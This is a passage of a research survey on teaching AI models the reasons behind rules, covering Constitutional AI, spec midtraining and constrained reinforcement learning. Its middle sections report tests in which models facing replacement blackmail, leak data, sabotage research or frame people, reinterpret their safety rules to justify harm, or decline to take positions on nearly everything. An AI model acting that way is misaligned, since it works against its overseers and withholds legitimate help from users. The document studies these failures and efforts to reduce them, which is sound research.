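*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges, who look for the pattern in earlier cases and may find that several possible rules fit it. But a judge also gives reasons for each decision, which later judges can use when they apply it to new facts, whereas a preference label comes without reasons.

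### From 16 principles to one number

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful replies, so they wrote 16 principles and had language models apply them.

In the first stage, a model answered a provocative request, criticised its own answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model wrote in its critique that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on the original request and the rewritten answer, leaving out the critique. In this example the rewritten answer also mentioned privacy, so the reason for the objection was still in the training data. A rewritten Hale reply would more likely omit Hale, and a model trained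 on it would have no sign that anyone had objected to his appearance.

The critiques would have been an unreliable record of the reasons anyway, since Bai and colleagues found them often inaccurate or overstated. The rewritten answers were still generally less harmful than the originals, and in large models, asking for a rewrite without a critique worked almost as well.

The second stage uses comparisons, and the principle drops out after the first step:

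| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A feedback model compares two replies | The replies and one principle, drawn at random from the 16 | The probability that one reply is better |
| A preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) learns from these probabilities | The replies and probabilities, plus people's choices of the more helpful reply | One score for any reply |
| Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant | The assistant's reply and its score | A changed assistant |

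Because the principle varies at random from one comparison to the next, the preference model in effect learns an average over principles. If p_k is the probability that the feedback model prefers reply A to reply B under principle k, the average is

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₆) / 16,

and the preference model's scores for the two replies should end up about ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄)) apart.

Suppose two replies differ only in that one of them names Martin Hale. Under a privacy principle, the feedback model prefers the other reply with a probability of 90%. Under the remaining 15 principles, which don't concern privacy, the probability is 50%. The average is then 52.5%, and the replies' scores differ by 0.1. If the feedback model had applied the privacy principle every time, the scores would have differed by 2.2. The average would also be 52.5% if the feedback model very slightly preferred the reply without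 the name under all 16 principles, so the preference model can't distinguish a strong preference under one principle from a slight preference under all of them.

These numbers are invented, and they probably exaggerate the dilution in the 2022 constitution. Many of its principles were similar and concerned harm in general, so a serious disclosure would have counted against a reply under several of them. The dilution would be worse in a constitution of distinct, narrow rules, which someone who wants to identify the broken rule would prefer to write.

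Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before it chose. The decisive fault could have appeared in that reasoning, but only the final probability went into the preference data. These probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%, and training worked better when the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Confident objections to a swearword and to the disclosure of a medical history would then both enter the data as 60%.

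When reinforcement learning went on too long, the assistant began adding stock reassurance to most of its answers to provocative prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Presumably comforting replies had tended to win comparisons, and the preference model had learned to score replies partly on their comforting tone. Bai and colleagues reported better behaviour after they rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction.

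*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to draft a reply, check it against each principle of a constitution it has been given, and revise it, leaving a written trace of the checks. The constitution changes from prompt to prompt, so the model can't just learn a single set of rules. But the reward still comes largely from judges that compare whole responses, so a revision could presumably be rewarded even if the trace named the wrong principle as the one broken. Other graders score each rule separately, and a later section discusses whether this is worth the cost.

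### Twenty specific principles or nine general ones

If you could tell from the scores which principles lay behind them, changing the principles should change the scores. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled test of this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They wrote four principles for each of five worrying traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. A feedback model used these principles to compare pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a preference model on the results. The feedback model then compared the same pairs under nine general principles, such as choosing the answer that was less risky for humanity in the long run.

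On some traits, the two preference models favoured the harmless answer almost equally often. Someone who saw only those scores could hardly have told whether the constitution contained a rule about power or a general concern for humanity. The models differed on questions about an AI's right to define its own identity, where the model based on general principles favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to what is good for humanity. These questions distinguished the two constitutions, although nobody had designed them to do so.

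Assistants trained on the general principles also declined to take a position on nearly everything, including whether a country should welcome immigrants, although none of the principles included this. The training comparisons concerned an AI's own desires and interests. Many of the preferences in them fit both "don't express a desire for power" and "don't express opinions", and the assistants seem to have learned something closer to the second.

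Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. The general principles also seemed to work only with the largest, 175-billion-parameter preference model, even though smaller ones were trained on the same data. The researchers concluded that detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

### Explaining the rules before showing the behaviour

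Anthropic's shift towards explanation in its 2026 constitution rests on the argument that rules are predictable and easy to check, but judgement copes better with situations nobody foresaw. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) recounts this argument. Several groups tested in 2026 whether explanations produce better judgement.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage called midtraining between a model's pretraining and its fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its spec and the reasons behind it. Fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour follows as usual.

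In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the fine-tuning data consisted of chats in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These choices could reflect a preference for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the choices by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats. Afterward, the first copy preferred more affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and economics.

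In terms of Bayes' rule, the documents changed the prior odds between two explanations that the chats couldn't separate.

But the documents could also have taught the values by themselves, with the cheese contributing nothing. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked for this when they repeated the experiment on six models. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, the quantity of interest is

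[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)].

The first bracket is the effect of the documents on a model that also trains on the cheese chats, and the second is their effect on a model that doesn't. If the documents make both models more pro-American by the same amount, the result is zero. A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese chats.

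| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | **+0.16** |
| Gemma | **+0.12** | +0.04 (marginal) |
| OLMo | −0.01 | **+0.09** |
| Qwen | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Mistral-Nemo | **+0.20** | +0.01 |
| Granite | **+0.08** | **+0.06** |

The six results in bold are statistically clear. The documents can therefore change how a model interprets ambiguous examples, but they did so reliably for both values only in Granite. In Llama, the family that Li and colleagues used, the affordability result didn't replicate. The replication wasn't exact because some of the original data and scoring code wasn't public.

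Li and colleagues also tested something closer to a real safety problem. In tests of *agentic misalignment*, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has an opportunity to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The spec for this experiment explained why fear of replacement can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary single-question conversations, without any email or tools. The table gives the share of test runs in which the model misbehaved:

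| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning about the spec | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same conversations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues got similar figures when they trained Qwen2.5 themselves (44% with the conversations alone and 6% with the documents first). In Qwen3, most of the effect came from the conversations. With enough of them, the figures for both methods came close to zero and the documents no longer gave an advantage.

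That experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the rules, because the documents contained both. Li and colleagues therefore wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated the rules without explanation, the second added the reasons for each, and the third broke each rule into many subrules to match the second in length. They used the same amount of training for each spec. Both longer specs reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules, so reasons weren't the only thing that helped.

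The reasons helped more clearly against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, the rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In Qwen3, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. Explaining a rule's purpose may make it harder for a model to argue that the rule doesn't apply, or even that it requires the harmful action.

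### Correct behaviour, with and without the reasoning

Examples can also include the reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in tests like the one with the email agent. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of runs.

The researchers first built thousands of similar scenarios and collected about 10,000 transcripts in which the model didn't take the unethical option. Fine-tuning on these only reduced the rate to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour in nearly the same situation as the test.

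They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt, asking the model, for example, to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The model still avoided the unethical option in these transcripts, but it tended to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of passing over the opportunity. Training on the best set reduced misalignment to about 3%. The results were similar when every set contained 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

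The cheese problem may arise here too. A transcript in which a model does its work and ignores compromising emails fits "don't use people's secrets against them", but it also fits "do the assigned task" and "don't bring up emails about affairs". A transcript in which the model explains why blackmail would be wrong fits fewer rules. But the best instruction also included several other requirements, such as leaving final decisions to people. The new transcripts may therefore have shown somewhat better conduct as well as better reasoning, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two.

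The most efficient data looked quite unlike the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice but doesn't have to act. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the scenarios modelled on the tests, with misalignment around 1%. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude compared each reply with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misalignment was 19%, so the quality of the advice mattered. Again, though, the rewriting could have changed the recommendations as well as the reasons for them.

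The advice also seemed to generalise further, as the model trained on it did best on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried documents about the constitution. Combined with stories about admirable AIs, these documents reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same behaviour as the documents.

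### A small number of contrary examples

Baines and colleagues' main experiment tested what happens when later training pushes the other way. In an invented world, AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk might follow a charter that sets out who qualifies and who takes precedence, or might choose the crew that leaves the most profit. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives pointed to the same crew, and tested it on assignments in which the motives conflicted.

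The model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a model midtrained on unrelated text. This is a stronger version of the cheese result. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) instead showed a clerk choosing profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. Even a billion tokens of midtraining raised it only to 17%.

The collapse is less strange than it looks from the percentages, because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives and so gave no evidence about which to prefer. The rest all favoured profit. Suppose the documents make the charter nine times as likely as profit, and a learner expects one example in ten to be wrong. The first example that favours profit makes the odds even, and the second makes profit nine times as likely as the charter. A learner that reasoned this way would have abandoned the charter long before the 164th such example.

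Another result is harder to reconcile with the simple calculation. Baines and colleagues tried a mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fit both. By the calculation, the two groups should cancel out and leave the odds at nine to one for the charter, but most of the benefit of midtraining disappeared. Perhaps the model learned that clerks follow no consistent motive, a possibility the calculation leaves out.

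The change was also hard to detect by questioning the model. The model trained with contrary examples could answer questions about the charter, recite its criteria and endorse rule-following over profit about as well as the model trained without those examples. A model can evidently repeat all the rules without using them to decide what to do.

The experiment also tested rules that the documents described but the fine-tuning never demonstrated. Seven clauses of the charter could decide the choice of crew. When the fine-tuning examples followed the charter throughout but never turned on two of these clauses, models learned the other five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. They followed the missing two less often:

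| Model | Midtrained on unrelated text | Midtrained on the charter |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 37% |

Part of this modest gain came from worked examples in the documents, and the gain shrank when the researchers replaced those examples with general description. In an invented programming language, fine-tuning on 1,024 examples raised GLM-4.5-Air's use of the rules they demonstrated from 76% to 91%, but lowered its use of the other rules from 75% to 50%.

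Writing a clause into a constitution therefore doesn't ensure that a model will apply it. If the training examples never depend on the clause about private people, the model may be able to quote it and still tell the story about Hale.

### Why the studies disagree

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported another disappointing result. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), mostly fictional or journalistic accounts of AIs that chose the better of two actions. They trained a second copy on accounts of AIs that chose the worse action, and a third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

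The copies scored in the expected order on questions close to the documents. On more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same, and both did better than the third on some tests. When the models worked as agents, OpenAI found no significant difference among the three on average. The researchers suggest that documents about misbehaviour might help by drawing a model's attention to the subject, whichever action the AI in the story takes.

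In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that giving reasons for the rules in a model's constitution made little difference when reinforcement learning rewarded the model for breaking them. However, they tested only one 20-billion-parameter model and trained it on each constitution only once.

The studies used the same general idea under quite different conditions:

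| Study | What the documents contained | What training came next | Where the researchers looked for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Discussion of a spec and its reasons | Conversations that agreed with the spec | Agents threatened with replacement |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Discussion of Claude's constitution, and stories | General chats, then rewards for harmlessness | Similar agents, and a broader assessment |
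| Baines and colleagues | Office paperwork from an invented world | Assignments that fit two motives, sometimes with contrary examples | Assignments where the motives conflicted |
| OpenAI | Accounts of AIs making a choice | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training | A wide range of conversations and agent tasks |

The later training probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Documents helped most when the examples that followed agreed with them, or at least didn't contradict them. OpenAI's model got no examples of the intended behaviour after its documents, and in Li and colleagues' experiments, documents alone achieved far less than documents and examples together.

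The kind of rule may matter as well. A model that understands why blackmail is wrong can work out that framing a colleague is wrong too, and its pretraining contains plenty of human writing to the same effect. But a clerk can't work out from a charter's aim of fairness that crews with more deferrals this quarter come before crews with a better registry rank, so the model has to remember that rule. The 53% and 37% are therefore better evidence about how models learn procedures from descriptions than about how they apply a moral reason to new cases.

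Baines and colleagues provide a partial test of this explanation, because they also added contrary examples to Li and colleagues' experiment on agents facing replacement. With 2% contrary examples, misalignment in the midtrained Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model not trained on the documents, so the documents still prevented about half of the misbehaviour. Qwen3 was more resistant, returning to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were contrary. The effects of documents about ethics do seem to withstand contradiction better than those of documents about shipping, though the two experiments also used different models and amounts of text.

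These caveats do little to weaken Kutasov and colleagues' most striking result, the fall from 15% to 3%, because it came from better example replies and involved no midtraining. But that result comes from one company's models and tests, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work. Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once and may not have used the best training methods, since AI companies publish few details of theirs.

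### From demonstrations to disapproval

Most of this evidence comes from demonstrations of good replies rather than verdicts on bad ones. The two early constitutional studies used comparisons, but neither tested whether adding reasons to the principles changed what the assistant learned. No experiment in this section compared models told only that a reply was bad with models also told why.

The idea behind midtraining should in principle work for rejected replies as well as approved ones. Documents that explain a developer's rules make some explanations of an ambiguous example more likely than others. If a model has read that its developer worries about the privacy of people who can't object, it has grounds to suspect that the Hale reply was rejected because it violated Hale's privacy.

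Putting the reasoning into the examples is harder when the training signal is disapproval. A reply that the model imitates can explain why blackmail would be wrong, and the model learns the explanation along with the behaviour. A rejected reply contains nothing worth imitating, so someone would have to write a better reply that explains what was wrong with the first, and the model would then be learning from a demonstration again.

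Verdicts also tend to reach a model through reinforcement learning, where there is less evidence and it is less consistent. Kutasov and colleagues mention similar effects when they used the same kinds of prompts in reinforcement learning, but they give no figures. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining increased charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on them without written reasoning. When they let the model reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter's phrases and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

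A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether the documents determine which rule the model learns from the verdicts. A developer could midtrain one copy of the ibuprofen assistant on documents about the dangers of quoting doses and another on documents about the privacy of neighbours. Both copies would then get the same verdicts, "bad" for replies that contain both a dose and a neighbour's name and "good" for replies that contain neither. If the documents determine the rule, the first copy should afterwards avoid doses and the second should avoid names. As with the cheese example, the developer would also need copies that read the documents but never got the verdicts, to check whether the documents alone produce the difference.

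The verdicts would have to be accurate. If raters mistook a few private people for public figures and approved stories about them, those approvals would be the only evidence in the data that distinguished names from doses, and they would support the wrong conclusion. In the shipping experiment, 164 such examples outweighed 190 million tokens of explanation.

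## Cost learning: which constraint was violated, and at which step

A constitution puts its rules into words, but designers of robots and self-driving cars often can't state theirs precisely enough for a computer to check. They instead train a cost function on people's judgements, and a single judgement may cover hundreds of actions.

The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step t, an agent in state s_t takes an action a_t, which earns a reward r and incurs K separate costs, c₁ to c_K. The state and action also determine how likely each next state is. The agent looks for a policy that

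maximises E[Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)] while keeping E[Σ_t c_i(s_t, a_t)] ≤ b_i for every i from 1 to K,

where E is the average over episodes (complete runs of the task) and b_i is the budget for cost i. Many versions also give later steps less weight. Because the budget applies to the average, single episodes may exceed it. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, call this a soft constraint. "Use at most 3 units of energy on average" is soft, and "never use more than 3 units" is hard.

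Suppose a warehouse robot has to cross this floor, moving one cell at a time up, down, left or right:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | | wet | wet | |
| **Row 2** | start | people | people | goal |
| **Row 3** | | shelf | shelf | |
| **Row 4** | | | | |

The robot can't enter the shelves, and its reward is higher the sooner it arrives. One cost counts steps on wet floor and the other counts steps among people. Both constraints are hard, with budgets of 0. The robot could go straight through the people in three steps or over the wet floor in five, but only the seven-step route round the shelves is allowed.

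An observer who marks a route "unsafe" doesn't say which constraint was violated or in which cell. Like a "bad" verdict on a reply, the label is an OR over rules, but also over steps. In an episode of 500 steps with two constraints, any of 1,000 possible violations could explain the label. When a constraint has a budget above zero, the violation may not be attributable to a single step. If the robot is allowed two steps on wet floor, the third exceeds the budget, but the first two contributed just as much.

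### From a label on an episode to a label on each step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents a method for turning such labels into a cost for each step. An evaluator watches an episode divided into segments and marks a segment "unsafe" if it contains any unsafe step. A segment can range from one step to the whole episode.

The obvious approach is to estimate how likely each step is to be safe and multiply the estimates, since a segment is safe only if all its steps are. But with 500 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, the product is already below 1%, and training on such small numbers is unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead copy the segment's label onto every step in it and train a classifier to predict the copied labels. Its ideal estimate for a given step is

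P(safe) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe),

where the two counts are how often that step occurs in segments with each label. If the estimate is below one half, the step gets a cost of 1, and otherwise it gets 0.

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, an unsafe step occurs only in unsafe segments, so it always gets a cost. A harmless step also gets a cost if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. In the warehouse, the empty top-left corner is on the way to the wet floor. If it appears in 30 unsafe episodes and 10 safe ones, its estimated probability of being safe is 25%, and the classifier assigns it a cost. The starting cell appears in every episode, so it gets a cost whenever more than half the episodes are unsafe.

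This is a serious problem early in training. In driving simulations, the untrained agent behaved so dangerously that an evaluator would have had to mark every long segment "unsafe". Chirra and colleagues therefore used a label for every step in those simulations.

The errors are at least cautious ones. Given accurate labels that cover every state, an agent that stays within budget on the learned cost also does so on the true cost. But the caution can feed on itself. An agent that wrongly treats an area as dangerous avoids it and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. More labels and shorter segments should reduce such errors, though only single-step segments guarantee their absence. (The next section covers what theory says about the value of step-level feedback.)

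To reduce the number of labels needed, the method shows the evaluator an episode only if it contains enough states that have not appeared in any labelled episode. Requests for labels therefore become less frequent as training goes on. In one comparison with roughly equal numbers of labels, this worked better than choosing episodes at random or choosing those on which the classifier was least certain.

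The table gives some of the results. Those for agents trained with a known cost come from the best of several runs, while the others are averages over six runs, so the comparison slightly exaggerates how much worse agents do when they have to learn the cost.

| Simulated task | Steps per label | Episodes labelled | Reward, learned cost | Reward, known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 890 | 36.4 | 45.3 |
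| Car Circle | 500 | 1,063 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 4,170 | 2,783 | 2,947 |
| Point Goal | 1 | 7,892 | 24.7 | 26.2 |
| Point Push | 1 | 6,409 | 2.7 | 6.0 |

With the learned cost, the agents violated the constraint in at most 1.9% of steps in the first three tasks and stayed within budget on average in the other two. But Point Goal needed a label for each of the 1,000 steps in each of 7,892 episodes, or nearly eight million labels, which is more than any human evaluator could have supplied. As in every task, the labels came from a script that knew the true cost.

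Whole-episode labels worked in tasks with only one kind of constraint, such as a speed limit or a boundary. In the driving simulations, the car could violate several kinds, by leaving the road, driving backwards, speeding or getting too close to another vehicle. The evaluator gave all of these the same label, so labelling every step showed when a violation happened but not which rule the car had broken.

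### Charging each step for the change in risk

Copying the label treats every step of an unsafe episode alike. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, instead estimate how much each step reduces the chance that the evaluator would still accept the episode. They assume that a violation can't be undone, so this chance never rises. Their model writes it as a product of one factor per step, each between 0 and 1:

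P(still acceptable after t steps) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_t.

Training adjusts the factors until their products match the labels. The cost of a step with factor q is −ln q. If four steps have factors of 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.95, the episode has a 27% chance of being acceptable. The costs are 0.02, 0.03, 1.20 and 0.05, so the third step accounts for nearly all of the total. Because these costs add up over an episode, ordinary methods for constrained reinforcement learning can use them. A designer who wants at least 90% of episodes to be acceptable sets the budget at −ln 0.9, or about 0.11.

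The model also keeps a running summary of the episode, so it can assign a higher cost to the same action after a series of earlier violations. Unlike Chirra and colleagues' method, it doesn't require the true budget as an input.

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, each with a hidden budget of 25. The trained agents' average cost was below 25 in all of them. Eight of the tasks allowed a comparison with Chirra and colleagues' method, and the new agents earned more reward in six of those. The older method was often more cautious than necessary. On one task its agents averaged a cost of 1.6, compared with 16.2 for the new method.

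These results relied on more than one label per episode, though. The evaluator, again a script, reported every 20 steps, or every 5 in shorter tasks, whether the episode was still acceptable, and the model had already trained on older labelled data. When Low and colleagues used only one label at the end of each episode, agents exceeded the budget in two of four tasks, with an average cost of 51 in one of them.

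The learned costs tended to peak around the step at which the true total passed 25. This is good evidence that the method can find when an episode became unacceptable, but weaker evidence that it finds the steps responsible, because under a cumulative budget the steps before the limit is crossed also add to the total. Low and colleagues describe the learned costs as useful stand-ins and don't claim to recover the true ones.

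They also ran a small test in which a human evaluator watched a simulated running robot and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled episodes per run, the robot stayed up in 20 of 30 test episodes, compared with 15 for Chirra and colleagues' method. The robot could fall forwards or backwards, but the labels didn't record which.

### When a merged cost stops working

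In the warehouse, suppose the learner has done as well as it possibly could. Its merged cost is 1 in each of the four marked cells and 0 everywhere else, with a budget of 0. This cost predicts the observer's label on every possible route, so no further label could reveal anything wrong with it. The trouble starts when the rules change:

| Rules | Robot with two separate costs | Robot with the merged cost |
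|---|---|---|
| No wet floor, no people | 7 steps, round the shelves | 7 steps, round the shelves |
| Wet floor now allowed | 5 steps, over the wet floor | 7 steps if the manager keeps the cost, or 3 steps through the people if the manager drops it |
| Up to 2 steps on wet floor allowed | 5 steps, over the wet floor | 7 steps if the budget stays at 0, or 3 steps through the people if the manager raises it to 2 |

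After a rule change, every available setting of the merged cost makes the robot either take a needless detour or go through the people.

Here the manager could fix the merged cost by looking at the map and deleting the two wet cells by hand. The manager can do this because the violations have been located, so step-level blame helps somewhat with finding the constraint. But the repair is much harder when the cost is a neural network whose inputs are speed, position and distance to other vehicles. It also fails if a cell is both wet and crowded, because the cost is 1 whether one constraint applies or both do.

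### Inferring constraints from an expert

Sometimes designers have examples of good behaviour instead of labels. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* tries to infer the constraints from both what an expert does and the high-reward actions the expert doesn't take. If an expert walks round the shelves when another route is less than half as long, a constraint presumably rules out the shorter route.

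That inference requires knowing what the expert wants. If the expert wants to arrive quickly, the detour suggests a constraint, but the expert may just prefer the quiet aisle. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that it is rarely possible to tell from behaviour alone whether somebody is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both. Like most researchers in this area, they assume the reward is known.

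Gaurav and colleagues' method alternates between two steps. It finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current cost, then raises the cost of the policies found so far while keeping the expert's cost within budget. In theory, the steps repeat until the best remaining policy is the expert's. The budget can't be learned separately, because doubling both the cost and the budget changes nothing, so they fix it in advance. Their framework allows for several costs, but the method learns only one, which has to account for all the constraints the expert obeyed.

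Even with a known reward, many sets of constraints explain the same behaviour. At one extreme, the learner could forbid everything the expert didn't do. Researchers commonly avoid this by choosing the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. In the warehouse, this forbids too little. The smallest sets that make the seven-step route the best one contain two cells, and there are six such pairs. One pair is the first wet cell and the first cell with people. Another includes the empty top-left corner, which nobody has a rule against. Every pair allows at least two of the four cells that are actually forbidden, and a robot with a different destination might drive through them.

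The result changes if the learner chooses among kinds of floor instead of single cells. It then has to forbid both wet floor and people, because allowing either would open a shorter route. So the convention works here only if somebody has already divided the floor into the right categories.

### What an active constraint conceals

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse problem, in which the constraints are known and the learner infers the reward. Its main theorem depends on whether a constraint is *active*, meaning the expert uses up the constraint's whole budget.

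One of their examples has a single state and two actions, worth 0 and 2. Without constraints, the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to its value, so it picks the better one 88% of the time. If a constraint limits that to 75%, the expert picks the better action exactly 75% of the time, as an unconstrained expert would if that action were worth only ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who knows about the limit can conclude only that the action is worth at least 1.1, because any higher value would lead to the same behavior.

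In general, for experts with this kind of randomness, the rewards that explain the behaviour are all those of the form

r = r₀ + (shaping) + Σ λ_i c_i, with every λ_i ≥ 0,

where r₀ is a reward that would explain the behaviour without any constraints, and the sum runs over the active constraints only. The shaping term covers changes that never affect the best behaviour, such as paying the agent for entering a state and charging it back on leaving. Each active constraint therefore adds a further way for the reward to vary without any visible effect.

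The same mathematics explains why a penalty can look like a constraint. In the example, limiting the better action to 75% has exactly the same effect as imposing a penalty of 0.9 on it. The two produce different behaviour only when something changes. If the action's value rises from 2 to 3, the expert with the limit still chooses it 75% of the time, while the expert with the penalty chooses it 89% of the time. When several constraints are active, a single modified reward can include all the penalties and fit the behaviour as well as the separate constraints do.

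An inactive constraint causes the opposite problem. If the limit were 95%, the expert would choose the better action 88% of the time, as if there were no limit. The observer could then infer the reward but not the constraint. A learner that infers constraints from an expert can therefore find only those that the expert had some reason to break.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the consequences in a grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas. Some learners knew about the restrictions and inferred only the reward. Others ignored them, so the inferred reward had to account for everything the expert avoided. The table shows how far each learner fell short of the best possible result, judged by the expert's true reward:

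| Learner | Restrictions in force | Restrictions lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the restrictions, considers rewards only in edge cells | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Knows the restrictions, considers rewards in any cell | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the restrictions, considers rewards only in edge cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the restrictions, considers rewards in any cell | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Two of the learners did not model the restrictions. The more flexible one performed much better than the other while the restrictions applied, but much worse once they were lifted. It was flexible enough to encode the restrictions in its reward, so it kept avoiding areas that were now open. A developer who compared the two only under the original restrictions would have chosen the one that performed worse without them.

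People's preferences usually mix goals and safety too, and both may be unknown in advance. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) considers users who want different things but agree on what is unsafe. Lin and Brown prove that if everyone dislikes unsafe behaviour strongly enough, a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will rank every safe episode above every unsafe one. But the model also learns what the majority wants. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the model overrated that group's goals, which could interfere with a new task.

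Lin and Brown therefore learn a set of skills from the preferences and train a second policy to combine them for the new task. The skills are mostly safe because the people who judged them preferred safe behaviour. The method greatly reduced violations in simulation, but it doesn't produce a list of constraints that a designer could edit.

### Dividing a violation among several agents

When several agents act together, the learner must also work out whose action caused a shared violation. Suppose three robots push a heavy package and it hits an obstacle. If all three get the same penalty, they may all stop pushing, even though only one needed to steer.

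Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, divide the penalty according to influence. They start from a formula for the shared constraint, such as the distance between the package and the nearest obstacle, and charge a cost only when the violation becomes worse than it has been so far in the episode. They then calculate how strongly a small change in each robot's action would affect the worst violation, including its delayed effects. If z_i is that sensitivity for robot i, N is the number of robots and Δc is the new cost, robot i pays

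N × Δc × z_i / (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N).

With sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1 and a new cost of 0.2, the three robots receive costs of 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06. The average is still 0.2, so the team's total cost is unchanged.

With one obstacle, the robots delivered the package without a collision in 36% of episodes, compared with 7% for a similar method that gave every robot the same penalty. With three obstacles, the figures were 3.5% and 2.2%. The other method also calculated its costs differently, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the blame among the robots.

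The sensitivity measures the size of an action's effect but not its direction. The method can therefore assign the same cost to a robot that pushed hard to keep the package away from the obstacle as to one that pushed hard towards it. It also needs a formula for the constraint and a simulator that allows the sensitivities to be calculated, so it doesn't apply when the designer has only the label "unsafe". If the formula combines several conditions, the cost at each moment depends on whichever is furthest from being met. The training signal gives each robot its share of the blame but doesn't identify which condition failed.

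### Which methods keep the constraints apart

| Method | What the learner starts with | What it learns | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirra and colleagues | Labels on segments | A cost for each step | Merged |
| Low and colleagues | Labels on episodes, complete or so far | A cost for each step, given what came before | Merged |
| Gaurav and colleagues | An expert's behaviour and a known reward | One cost | Merged, if there were several |
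| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | An expert's behaviour and known constraints | The reward | Separate, because somebody supplied them |
| Lin and Brown | Many people's preferences | Safe skills | Never stated |
| Zheng and colleagues | A formula for the constraint and a simulator | Each agent's share of the blame | Merged into the worst violation |

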